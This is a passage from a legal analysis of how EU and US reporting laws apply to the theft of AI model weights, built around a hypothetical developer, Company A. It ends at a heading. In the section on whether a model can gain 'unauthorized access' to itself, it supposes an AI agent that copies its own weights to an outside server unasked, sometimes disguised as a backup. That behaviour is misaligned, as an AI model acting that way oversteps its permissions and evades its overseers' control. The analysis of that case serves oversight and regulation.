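The Act also requires manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. If the thief broke in through a flaw in Company A's own coding tool, Company A would have to report the flaw, regardless of what the thief took. If the flaw was in another company's software, that company would have to report it once it learned of the attack. That supplier might then tell the authorities how the thief got in without knowing that the thief had taken model weights.

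The first two deadlines are the same as under NIS2, and so is the third for a severe incident. Orrick reports that the Commission's guidance interprets "becoming aware" the same way. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers file through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and a national CSIRT.

That CSIRT may be in a different country from the one that receives the NIS2 report. Suppose Company A takes its security decisions in the United States, has its EU security team in the Netherlands and employs most of its EU staff in Ireland. Under NIS2, it would report in the Netherlands because its EU security operations are there. The Cyber Resilience Act does not consider where security operations are located, so under that law the company would probably report in Ireland.

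The two laws also have different rules for telling customers about incidents. NIS2 requires a company to tell customers, where appropriate, about a significant incident that is likely to disrupt its service. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about every severe incident. A manufacturer would therefore find it difficult to keep an incident reported under the Act out of the news.

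| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Variant 1: weights only | Probably reportable, as the theft of a trade secret | Probably not reportable, unless the intruder could also alter a released product |
| Variant 2: weights and chat logs | Very probably reportable, even if the weights are not a trade secret | Probably reportable if the logs came from an installed app |
| First report due | Thursday, 09:00 | Thursday, 09:00, if the incident is severe |
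| Second report due | Saturday, 09:00 | Saturday, 09:00, if the incident is severe |

The chat logs in variant 2 make both laws easier to apply. They are data related to a cloud service, so a malicious compromise of their confidentiality is significant under NIS2 whoever owns the stolen weights. If the logs came from customers who used the phone app, the servers behind that app also failed to protect sensitive data, which is close to the kind of failure the Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers. In variant 1, Company A could still report voluntarily under the Act. Addleshaw Goddard recommends considering this when a company is unsure how to classify an event, and under the Act a voluntary report creates no additional obligations for the company.

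## When a weight theft is also a personal data breach

A weight theft is a personal data breach only if it involves personal data, however valuable or dangerous the stolen model is. If the intruder also had access to chat logs, as in variant 2 of the Company A case, the company will almost certainly have to notify a European data protection authority within 72 hours, and will probably have to tell the chat users too. If the intruder took only the weights, whether the theft is a personal data breach depends on whether the weights themselves contain personal data. European authorities have disagreed about this, and developers have good reasons not to concede that they do.

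### When chat logs or staff records leak too

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to such data being lost, destroyed, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorization. Article 33 puts the duty to notify the regulator on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. Article 34 sets a higher threshold for telling the affected people, requiring it only when the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

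| Likely effect on people's rights and freedoms | What the controller must do |
|---|---|
| Risk is unlikely | Keep an internal record of the breach |
| Some risk | Also notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| High risk | Also tell the affected people without undue delay |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. Under its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), awareness works much as it does under NIS2, so the 72 hours start once the controller is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company that ignores an alert can violate the duty to notify.

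If staff already knew that the intruder had accessed the chat logs when they confirmed the theft on Wednesday at 09:00, the GDPR report is due on Saturday at 09:00, at the same time as the 72-hour notification under NIS2. If they found out about the logs only on Thursday morning, the GDPR deadline moves to Sunday morning, provided they had investigated promptly.

Company A might argue that the intruder could have opened the logs but never did. Good access records could prove this. If the records are incomplete, notifying is safer, since the EDPB confirms there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. The company can also report in phases. Its first notice should give approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences, and the measures it has taken or plans to take. These items all concern the personal data, so Company A could probably complete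 the notice without describing the stolen weights, although the authority can ask for more.

The risk to people in variant 2 is probably high. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the EDPB considers damage likely when a breach reveals information about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. The risk also depends on who receives the data, since a supplier who receives a file by mistake may delete it on request, but an intruder cannot be expected to do so.

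Company A would therefore have to send its users a dedicated message that explains the likely consequences and suggests how they can protect themselves. A press release or a blog post would not be enough. The company may have no contact details for people whom users mention in their chats, such as a former spouse or a patient, but the GDPR allows a public notice when contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. The company can delay telling people if the police advise that an early announcement would hamper their investigation.

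Encryption might remove both duties. If Company A had encrypted the logs with a state-of-the-art method and the intruder had not obtained the key, the logs would be unreadable to the intruder and the risk to users would be low. Encryption would not help if the intruder had taken over an account or program that decrypts the logs in normal use.

Staff records on the server often contain bank details and passport numbers, which criminals can use for identity theft. Training data scraped from public websites is less sensitive, and the EDPB accepts that disclosing data that is already public may be unlikely to pose a risk. A training set that includes customers' conversations or licensed medical records is more sensitive. The number of people affected counts in the risk assessment, but severe consequences for one person can be enough.

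Some of the logs might come from businesses that use the API. Company A would probably hold these as a processor, meaning it handles the data on those businesses' behalf. It would have to alert each business customer without undue delay and could not wait to assess the risk first. Each customer would then normally have its own 72 hours to decide whether to notify an authority. A single theft could therefore lead to hundreds of reports from companies that know nothing about the weights.

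A controller with its main establishment in the EU reports a cross-border breach to one lead authority. A controller with no EU establishment must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them. Company A's EU subsidiary sells the chat service, but it may not qualify as the main establishment if the American parent decides how to use the chat data. The company should settle this before a breach, because it could otherwise have only three days to identify and notify two dozen regulators.

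Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, and an authority can penalize inadequate security separately. The GDPR notice does not replace the NIS2 report. The European Commission has proposed relaxing the GDPR's notification threshold and deadline. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows the proposed changes marked up in the text of the law.

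### Do the weights themselves contain personal data?

A theft of weights alone is a personal data breach only if the weights contain personal data. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) points out that existing data protection law does not directly settle whether they do. A model has no record of a person that its developer can look up, correct or delete, but the right prompt can sometimes make it produce a real person's email address.

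In Opinion 28/2024, which guides the national authorities, the EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because such data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. A model built to supply information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. The authorities must decide case by case whether other models are anonymous.

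A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting a person's training data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. This must be true for every person in the training data, so a low average likelihood is not enough. The authority considers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology.

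Under the opinion, authorities should consider unintended disclosure of the model and access by unintended third parties. They should also assess direct access to the model, since a measure that stops it from revealing personal data in its answers may not stop someone who has the files from extracting that data. The EDPB says an authority might reach different conclusions about a public model and an internal one that only employees can use. Company A's unreleased model was internal until the theft, so if the company had relied on restricted access to call the model anonymous, it could no longer do so once the thief had copied the weights.

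Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had taken the opposite view five months earlier. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concluded that language models do not store personal data, and that merely storing a model is therefore not processing under the GDPR. On this view, Company A would have no personal data breach to report in variant 1.

The Hamburg authority bases its conclusion partly on how models handle text. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts the probability that one fragment follows another. The authority considers these probabilities patterns of language, not information about a particular Mia Müller. It contrasts them with vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a specific car or device and so to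 its owner or user. Denmark's authority has similarly compared AI models to statistical reports.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reply that the format of information does not matter. A JPEG of a person's face is personal data even though nobody can see the face in the file's raw bytes. They conclude that some language models are personal data in their own right. The EDPB also accepts that information can relate to a person when only a machine can read it. Their argument seems the better one where a model reliably completes a private individual's name with the right phone number, since anyone who has the weights can then use them to look up that number.

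The Hamburg authority's other argument rests on the Court's rule that a method of identifying someone counts only if it is legal and does not take disproportionate time, cost and labor. Researchers had reported extracting training data with about $200 worth of queries, but the authority objected that this figure left out their expertise, their time and the work of comparing the results with terabytes of training data. It also suspected that some extraction attacks would be illegal in Germany.

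This reasoning is less persuasive for people who steal weights than for a chatbot's ordinary users, because a group able to steal a frontier model probably has the necessary expertise. The fact that the thief broke the law doesn't settle the question either, because Company A can lawfully test its own model and check the results against the training data it already has. If those tests recover personal data, the weights contained it before the theft.

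Other German authorities are closer to the EDPB's view. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), has said language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The authority in Baden-Württemberg has noted that data coded as numbers can still identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The Hamburg paper was also meant to stimulate debate, so a developer would take a considerable risk by relying on it alone.

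### What a thief could extract from the weights

Under the EDPB's test, a model's status depends on experiments. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) measured whether models link named people to true facts about them. Its method covers 243 kinds of facts, words each question in several ways, and compares the probability that a model assigns to the true answer with the probabilities of false alternatives. Across 200 people and 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion parameters, memorization increased with model size and with how much the web contains about the person.

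Frontier models generally have more than 70 billion parameters, so they may well memorize more. But they memorize the most about people who are already well documented publicly, which reduces the harm from a leak. Staufer's method also illustrates an advantage of having the weights. Anyone who has them can calculate the probability of any answer, while a developer can withhold these probabilities from API customers.

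*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports a more alarming result. Diffusion language models fill in gaps using the text on both sides, whereas most chatbots write from left to right. The researchers took emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, masked only the personal details and tested whether the models could restore them. Fine-tuning LLaDA-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, raised the exact recovery rate from 1.4% to 40.5% for email addresses and from 0.3% to 28.9% for phone numbers.

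This was deliberately a worst case, in which an organization trains a model on its own sensitive records and later loses or has to release a redacted copy of them. The attacker has every word around the missing detail, and could guess some email addresses from a person's name and employer. Someone who stole only Company A's weights would not have that surrounding text unless they also took redacted training data from the same server. In that case, removing names and numbers from those files may protect people less than the company expects.

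An ordinary API customer has much less access to the model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) models an attacker who can send prompts and read the replies but can't see the weights or probabilities. The researchers send 5,000 prompts in each run and count a leak only if the result matches one of 86,689 real email addresses or 27,262 real phone numbers. They need these lists because models also invent plausible addresses. This supports the Hamburg authority's point that verification takes effort, though a criminal can check an email address by writing to it.

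A thief can also use fine-tuning to recover text that a model has memorized. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-405B before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and found that this training hides memorized books without removing them and that further fine-tuning can bring the text back. Some API customers can do this too. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how fine-tuning ChatGPT produced pieces of *New York Times* articles. But the developer monitors those customers, while a thief can try any number of methods on a private copy for years.

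Both of those papers concern published text, and none of these experiments measured how much personal data a frontier developer's full weights contain. But the results make it hard for a developer to assume that the amount is insignificant. A company that wants to call its model anonymous would have to attack the model as a thief would, with full access to the weights. The EDPB warns that passing such a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested.

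### The bind in a weights-only theft

If Company A reports variant 1 as a personal data breach, it concedes that its model contains personal data, which would have consequences well beyond the theft. Nolte and colleagues argue that people could then demand that the company give them access to their information in the model, correct it or erase it. Storing, fine-tuning or sharing the model would also count as processing personal data, which needs a legal basis each time.

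Erasure would be especially difficult. Nolte and colleagues tried to change one fact, the US president's last name, in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The edited model gave the new answer to the test question but still gave the old one to a related question. A company that had refused earlier erasure requests because it considered its model anonymous would also have to explain why it no longer did.

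If Company A does not notify the authority, and the authority later decides that the weights contained personal data, it can fine the company for failing to notify. The authority can also ask for the documents supporting the company's claim that the weights are anonymous. The EDPB says that if these documents do not show effective measures to anonymise the weights, the authority may conclude that the company has failed to meet its general duty to demonstrate compliance.

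Company A could submit a precautionary notice stating that it does not accept that the weights contain personal data. This would protect it from a charge of reporting late, but would invite the authority to examine the model. The company would more likely keep an internal record and argue that the weights are anonymous, and that if they are not, the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It could say that the facts a thief might recover are mostly public already and easier to find with a search engine. This approach avoids conceding that the weights contain personal data and, if the argument about risk is right, also satisfies Article 33.

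That argument is reasonable for a model trained on filtered public web pages, but much weaker if Company A trained the model on its customers' conversations, which were never public. Even an ordinary address can be dangerous if the wrong person learns it, as in the EDPB's example of an adoptive parent's name and address reaching a birth parent. If a weights-only theft did create a high risk, Company A would have to announce the breach publicly, because it could hardly identify and contact everyone in its training data.

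The data protection authority may learn of the theft anyway, because under EU law it is expected to exchange information with the cybersecurity authority that receives the NIS2 report. In variant 2 the company largely avoids the dilemma, because it must report the breach on account of the chat logs and can do so without taking a position on the weights.

### US state breach laws

Merken and Scarcella explain that the breach laws of the 50 US states sometimes require companies to notify regulators as well as individuals. Federal rules also apply to certain companies in sectors such as healthcare and finance. The state laws are much narrower than the GDPR because they cover only listed types of information. A typical list includes a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a bank account number and its access code. Many states add medical or biometric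 information, or an email address with its password.

The personal details that models tend to leak do not usually trigger a state law on their own. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) identifies birthdays, email addresses and home addresses as particularly susceptible to leakage, and reports finding many of them in C4 English, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text widely used for training. Variant 1 would therefore seldom require a notice, even if a court accepted that weights can contain personal information. An exception might be a model fine-tuned on tax or medical records and able to reproduce them.

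In variant 2, the duty depends on what each person typed. A user who pasted in a tax return with a Social Security number would probably be entitled to a notice, and a leaked diagnosis might require one in some states but not in others. Company A would have to search its American users' logs for listed information and sort the results by state. If a stranger may have read a user's conversation about a failing marriage, the user could be entitled to a warning in Germany but probably not in Texas.

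## How the definitions differ, and which thefts they miss

Under the general laws, Company A would probably have to report the silent theft of its weights to investors and to a European cybersecurity authority, and also to CISA once the CIRCIA rule takes effect. It would not have to report the theft under the AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, even though all three mention stolen weights. But the general laws mostly measure losses to the company, its customers or its investors, and none of them requires anyone to assess how dangerous the stolen model is.

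### Lost secrecy and later harm

When someone quietly copies a model's weights, the only immediate change is that the weights are no longer secret. A law can apply at that point if it counts lost confidentiality as an incident. CIRCIA's proposed rule does, because it covers the compromise of an information system. The SEC's definition does too, but the incident must also matter to investors. The GDPR counts lost confidentiality only when it affects personal data.

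Under other laws, reporting depends on the theft's later effects. The state AI laws generally cover a theft only if it leads to harm to people or property, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers one only if it threatens the security of a product. NIS2 mainly covers impaired services, but its rules for cloud providers also include the theft of trade secrets, so it covers Company A.

These tests have little to do with danger. If a faulty update took Company A's API offline for a day, the outage would endanger nobody, but it would be reportable under NIS2 and probably under CIRCIA, just as the theft would be. The state AI offices would not be entitled to a report of either event.

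When a theft meets one law's definition, the company must still comply with the others. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly adds its duties to those under other laws.

### Six ways to lose a model

The table shows how the laws apply to six events. It assumes that the model is Company A's unreleased one, that nobody is hurt, that no chat logs leak, that management considers the loss of a usable copy to be material, and that CISA's rule takes effect as proposed. "Reportable" means a report is probably due. The table omits US state breach laws, which would rarely apply to these events.

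| Event | State AI laws | EU AI Act and Code | SEC Item 1.05 | CIRCIA (proposed) | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies the weights | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Uncertain: "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | Reportable: "material" | Reportable: "substantial loss of confidentiality" | Reportable: "trade secrets" | Not reportable: "security of the product" | Uncertain: "personal data" |
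| An employee copies them to private storage | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Uncertain: "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | Reportable: "unauthorized occurrence" | Reportable: "substantial loss of confidentiality" | Reportable: "trade secrets" | Not reportable: "security of the product" | Uncertain: "personal data" |
| A thief takes them from a cloud host | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Uncertain: "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | Reportable by Company A, uncertain for the host: systems "owned or used" | Reportable by Company A, uncertain for the host: "substantial loss of confidentiality" | Reportable by Company A, uncertain for the host: "of the relevant entity" | Not reportable: "security of the product" | Uncertain: "personal data" |
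| A thief takes only part of them, or an encrypted copy | Not reportable: no "death or bodily injury" | Uncertain: "serious cybersecurity breach" | Uncertain: "material" | Uncertain: "substantial" | Uncertain: "commercial value" | Not reportable: "security of the product" | Not reportable: "unlikely to result in a risk" |
| A rival imitates the model through its public interface | Not reportable: no access to "model weights" | Not reportable: no exfiltration of "model weights" | Uncertain: "unauthorized occurrence" | Uncertain: "loss of confidentiality" | Uncertain: "trade secrets" | Not reportable: "security of the product" | Not reportable: no "breach of security" |
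| The model copies its own weights out without authorization | Uncertain: "deceptive techniques" | Uncertain: "(self-)exfiltration" | Reportable: "unauthorized occurrence" | Reportable: "substantial loss of confidentiality" | Reportable: "trade secrets" | Not reportable: "security of the product" | Uncertain: "personal data" |

The definitions treat theft by an employee the same as theft by an outsider. For a partial or encrypted copy, the answer is less certain and depends mostly on how much of the model the thief can use. A model missing a third of its layers will not run, and an encrypted file is useless without the key. AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter, so even a fragment would count as weights in California, but the theft would be reportable only if it injured someone.

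### Whose incident is a cloud theft?

Many developers keep their weights on another company's computers, so a single theft can be an incident for two companies. California's law is the clearest about which of them must report. The developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", wherever the files were stored. The cloud host does not have to report the theft under that law, even if only the host noticed it.

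Under the SEC rule and CIRCIA, renting the server does not relieve Company A of its duty to report, and the host has a separate duty only if the theft is serious enough for the host's own business.

NIS2 is harder to apply because the host is itself a cloud provider. The trade-secret criterion covers only secrets "of the relevant entity", and the weights are not the host's trade secret. However, another criterion covers malicious compromise of data stored in connection with a cloud service, which includes a customer's files. Both companies might therefore have to report, possibly in different countries. If the thief logged in with a password stolen from Company A, the host could argue that its service worked as intended by accepting a valid login. The rules do not clearly settle whether the theft would still be the host's incident.

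A cloud theft might also go unreported because each company has only some of the facts. Suppose one of the host's technicians copies a disk that holds the weights. The host may discover the copying without knowing what was on the disk, and treat it as minor misconduct. Company A knows what was on the disk but cannot see the host's internal logs, so it may never learn of the copying, and its reporting deadlines might never start. The GDPR addresses this problem for personal data by requiring the host to alert its customer. Company A would need a hosting contract that requires a similar alert for its weights.

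### Can a model gain "unauthorized access" to itself?

Suppose Company A uses an AI agent to run experiments on a new model, which also powers the agent. The company authorizes the agent to read the model's weights, which it needs to do for this work, but not to transfer them. Without being asked, the agent copies the weights to a rented server outside the company.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license-plate database in return for money had not broken the federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database. A lawyer could argue by analogy that the AI agent misused its access but did not gain unauthorized access.

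The argument would not help Company A much, because most of the general laws do not depend on the words "unauthorized access" or "malicious". The SEC's term, "unauthorized occurrence", does not require an intruder. CIRCIA's test for a substantial loss of confidentiality and NIS2's trade-secret criterion apply whatever the cause. The analogy matters more for tests that do refer to unauthorized access or malice, such as NIS2's criterion for malicious compromise of cloud data. It is unclear whether a program can act maliciously, and the company might prefer to call the event a malfunction.

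The deception category in the state AI laws could cover an agent that disguised the transfer as a routine backup, but not one that copied the files openly while nobody happened to be watching. The escaped copy could be equally dangerous in both cases.

The EU's Code of Practice deals with this event much more directly, treating the model somewhat like an insider threat. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, the Code's measures against such threats include background checks on staff and isolated test environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which supports reporting an escape that happens before the model's release.

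The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident fits a model's escape better than a human theft, because an agent that copies itself out is plausibly a "malfunctioning" AI system. Recital 115, an explanatory paragraph of the Act, refers to a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model", which seems to describe an escape during testing better than a break-in by a human thief. But an escape still has to lead to one of the harms the Act lists. CSIS includes a serious cybersecurity breach in the Act's definition, but that category comes from the Code.

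The Code's glossary weakens the case for reporting a harmless escape, because the Act's definition prevails wherever the Code uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, such as "serious incident". The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents does not resolve this conflict, because it covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the corresponding duty for general-purpose models.

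### Is imitation a breach at all?

A developer may lose as much business to distillation as to theft, but a rival that distills a model takes no weights, and the interface it queries works as designed.

The best argument for treating this as an incident is that the developer did not authorize it. Developers commonly forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models, and the SEC has told companies to interpret "cybersecurity incident" broadly. The argument is stronger when a rival opens thousands of accounts under false names, because it is acting even less like an ordinary customer.

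Ordinary distillation is probably not a breach under any of these laws. Customers who do it may break their contract with the developer, but that is different from breaking into a computer. The developer chose to give them the model's answers, so those answers were not confidential from the customers who received them. EU trade secrets law also generally allows people to observe, study and test a publicly available product. A listed developer might still have to discuss a damaging distillation campaign in its next quarterly report.

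Some forms of imitation come closer to theft. If a rival hijacks customers' accounts to send its questions, the hijacking is an intrusion whatever the rival does with the answers. A rival might also use the interface to recover something the developer meant to keep hidden. In 2024, researchers used the ordinary API to recover real weights, the final layer of two small OpenAI models, for less than $20 and without breaking into a server. A similar attack on Company A would belong partly in the table's row for partial copies.

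New York's legislators also considered distillation, but to regulate the companies that made distilled models. CSIS notes that an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered such models if they cost at least $5 million in computing. The legislators later removed the reference to distillation.

### The stolen model's danger

Suppose thieves steal two models from Company A. One makes advertising videos and is expected to earn billions of dollars. The other is a small biology model that cost $2 million to train. The company built it to study how AI might help someone design a pathogen and never intends to sell it.

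The theft of the biology model would be more dangerous than the theft of the video model but could produce fewer reports. The video model's theft would be reportable to investors, to CISA and under NIS2. The biology model's theft would probably not be material. The model's value as a trade secret is debatable, and CISA might not consider the loss substantial. The state AI laws would not cover the theft even after an injury, because the model is far below their computing threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation might then be necessary.

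NIS2 has one near-exception, a criterion that makes an incident significant if it is capable of causing death or considerable damage to someone's health. The theft of a model able to help make a pathogen arguably meets that test, though a company might answer that the thief's later decisions, not the theft, would cause the death. For most valuable models, the authority would not need to settle this, because the theft is already reportable as the loss of a trade secret. A model's danger can also matter indirectly under the SEC's test, through lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation. But neither law requires the company to test or describe what the stolen model can do.

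The form that CISA now uses for voluntary reports also covers how the thief got in, but not what the thief can now do. According to Mascellino, the version released in November 2026 includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. It also describes the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The answers should help CISA connect a theft at one developer with an intrusion at another.

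Danger was part of the test in the New York State Senate version from 2025, until legislators replaced it with the injury condition.

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. If Company A was already using its unreleased model internally, the office might have a summary of the model's risks that CISA lacked, even if only CISA knew about the theft.

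New York partly remedies this by allowing its new office to send such summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. California's statute expressly allows the state to pass on incident reports and whistleblower reports, but that provision does not mention risk summaries. In either state, a federal agency would need to know that a document existed before it could ask for it.

The EU Code connects the two kinds of information better. Signatories send the AI Office a risk report on each model by the time they release it, and they report serious incidents to the same office. If an incident materially undermines a company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the company must update the risk report. The theft of a model whose safety depended on monitoring its users would be a good reason for an update. But the AI Office might not yet have a risk report for an unreleased model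 like Company A's.

In California, an employee might disclose what the company does not, because SB 53 protects certain safety staff who tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to public safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk to include risks from the "storage" of a frontier model, so careless storage of the weights could qualify. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticizes the law for leaving individual employees to report imminent harm while the company need not act until harm has occurred. New York's employees have less protection because legislators removed the whistleblower provisions from the RAISE Act, according to CSIS.

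### Would a wider definition flood the agencies?

The main argument for a narrow definition is that too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* notes that commenters on CIRCIA shared this concern. Each report also contains details about a developer's security, so a large collection of them would be worth stealing.

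California's first definition was open to this objection. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, shows that the bill then covered any unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a foundation model's weights, whether or not it caused injury. A large developer might have had to report that an employee had accidentally opened a folder containing an obsolete model. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), explains that the bill's supporters narrowed it to address opposition, partly by limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

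But the same round of changes excluded models below the computing threshold, which already removed most of the potential reports. Epoch AI, a research group cited by CSIS, estimates that only three notable models exceeded the states' threshold as of May 2026. The true number is probably higher, because developers often keep their training figures private, but it is still small. RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks of leading models. Even if ten times as many thefts had gone unnoticed or undisclosed, a state office could have read every report.

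The risk of too many reports is therefore a weak reason to exclude confirmed thefts of complete frontier weights. The injury condition also fits poorly with SB 53's findings, in which the legislature wanted authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

A better objection, that the general laws already cover such thefts and another report would add little, may be true for Company A but not for every developer. For example, a private American company might sell its models only in the United States and have no relevant government contracts. While CISA's rule is pending, none of the laws in the table would require that company to report a silent theft of its best model to anyone.

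Lawmakers could fill this gap by making every confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights reportable, as Arnold and Llerena propose. Lawmakers could also require the report to describe the model's most dangerous known abilities. Developers who assess catastrophic risks under California law would have much of that information on file.

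## One theft, several filings: deadlines, duplicate work and conflicting statements

Company A's first report is due at 09:00 on Thursday, a day after its staff confirm the theft, and its public disclosure is due the following Wednesday. In between, it may have to report to a data protection authority, the EU's AI Office and the Defense Department, and also to CISA once the CIRCIA rule takes effect. All these reports describe the same break-in, but the company has to write them on different days, with different amounts of information, for readers who want different things.

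### The Company A calendar

The table gives the first deadlines under each law. In one column, they are counted from Wednesday at 09:00, when staff confirmed the theft. In the next, they are counted from Monday at 09:00, in case an authority decides that the alert already made the company aware.

| Report and recipient | Clock | Due if aware on Wednesday | Due if aware on Monday | Variant 1: weights only | Variant 2: weights and chat logs |
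|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning, to a national incident response team (CSIRT) | 24 hours from awareness | Thursday 09:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | Probably due | Very probably due |
| NIS2 notification, to the same CSIRT | 72 hours from awareness | Saturday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 | Probably due | Very probably due |
| Cyber Resilience Act warning and notification, to ENISA and a CSIRT | 24 and 72 hours from awareness | Thursday and Saturday 09:00 | Tuesday and Thursday 09:00 | Probably not due | Probably due if the logs came from an installed app |
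| GDPR notice, to a data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness | Saturday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 | Uncertain | Due |
| CIRCIA report, to CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Saturday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| Defense contract report, to the Defense Department | 72 hours from discovery | Saturday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 | Due only if the server held covered defense information | Same as variant 1 |
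| Code of Practice report, to the AI Office | Five days from awareness | Monday 09:00 | Saturday 09:00 | Due if the company signed the Code | Same as variant 1 |
| Form 8-K, to the SEC and the public | Four business days from the materiality decision | Following Wednesday | Following Wednesday | Due | Due |

The 8-K deadline is the only one in the table that excludes weekends. Management decided on Thursday that the loss was material, so the four business days start on Friday and the filing is due the following Wednesday. If that Monday were a federal holiday, the filing would be due on Thursday. The 72-hour deadlines would still fall on Saturday morning, when fewer of the company's lawyers are at work.

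Some duties have no date for the table. The state AI laws require no report because nobody has been injured. A developer that has not signed the Code might still have to report under the AI Act "without undue delay". In variant 2, state breach laws may entitle some American users to notices. These laws often allow 30 to 60 days and sometimes set no fixed deadline. The company must also write to its EU users without undue delay.

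If Company A is considered to have become aware on Monday, almost every deadline falls 48 hours earlier. The NIS2 early warning would have been due on Tuesday at 09:00, a day before staff confirmed the theft. After confirming it, Company A would have had 24 hours left to meet the 72-hour deadlines. The 8-K deadline would not change, because it runs from management's decision.

An authority is more likely to pick a moment between the alert and the confirmation, such as Monday evening if staff had ruled out a backup by then. The first warning would then be due on Tuesday evening, while staff were still investigating. The company's internal messages from those two days could therefore matter more than the reports.

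The next table counts the filings, including the final reports that some laws require weeks later.

| Filings | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2: early warning, notification and final report | 3 | 3 |
| SEC: Form 8-K | 1 | 1 |
| GDPR: notice to one lead authority | 0 | 1 |
| Code of Practice, if signed: first and final reports | 2 | 2 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, if the logs came from an app: warning, notification and final report | 0 | 3 |
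| CIRCIA, once in force | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |

The seven filings in variant 1 go to four recipients. The eleven in variant 2 go to six, or to seven if the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 require reports to CSIRTs in different countries. Without the Code, the app and the pending CIRCIA rule, there would be four filings in variant 1 and five in variant 2. These counts exclude progress updates, defense contract reports, US state notices and messages to users. They also assume that Company A has a main establishment in the EU for GDPR purposes. If it does not, the single GDPR notice could become as many as 27.

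### Different facts on different days

Suppose on Thursday the company believes the thief used a stolen password and copied everything in one transfer. On Friday evening it discovers that the copying began three weeks earlier. On Sunday it learns that the password was a distraction and that the thief got in through a flaw in its storage software. The early warning, Saturday's notifications and the following Wednesday's 8-K would give three different accounts of the theft, each matching what the company believed when it sent it.

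The company would have to correct its earlier accounts through an update or final report under NIS2, a further phase of the GDPR notice, a supplement to CISA and, if a statement to investors turns out to have been untrue, possibly a corrected 8-K. If it missed any required correction, a false statement would remain on file with a regulator.

Filings about the same theft can correctly give different numbers of affected people. Company A might tell a European authority that the breach affects 9,000 people, tell the Texas attorney general that it affects 310, and tell investors that it affects 40,000. The first number counts people in the EU, the second counts Texans who typed in a Social Security number, and the third counts everyone affected. A reporter who obtained all three documents might reasonably think they conflict.

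Filings that reach different judgments are harder to explain than filings that give different numbers. In variant 1, Company A would tell investors that the theft is material while saying, under the GDPR, that it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's business and the second concerns people whose data might be in the weights. It would be harder for the company to explain why it told investors the loss was minor and then sued the thief for $5 billion.

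### A public filing among confidential ones

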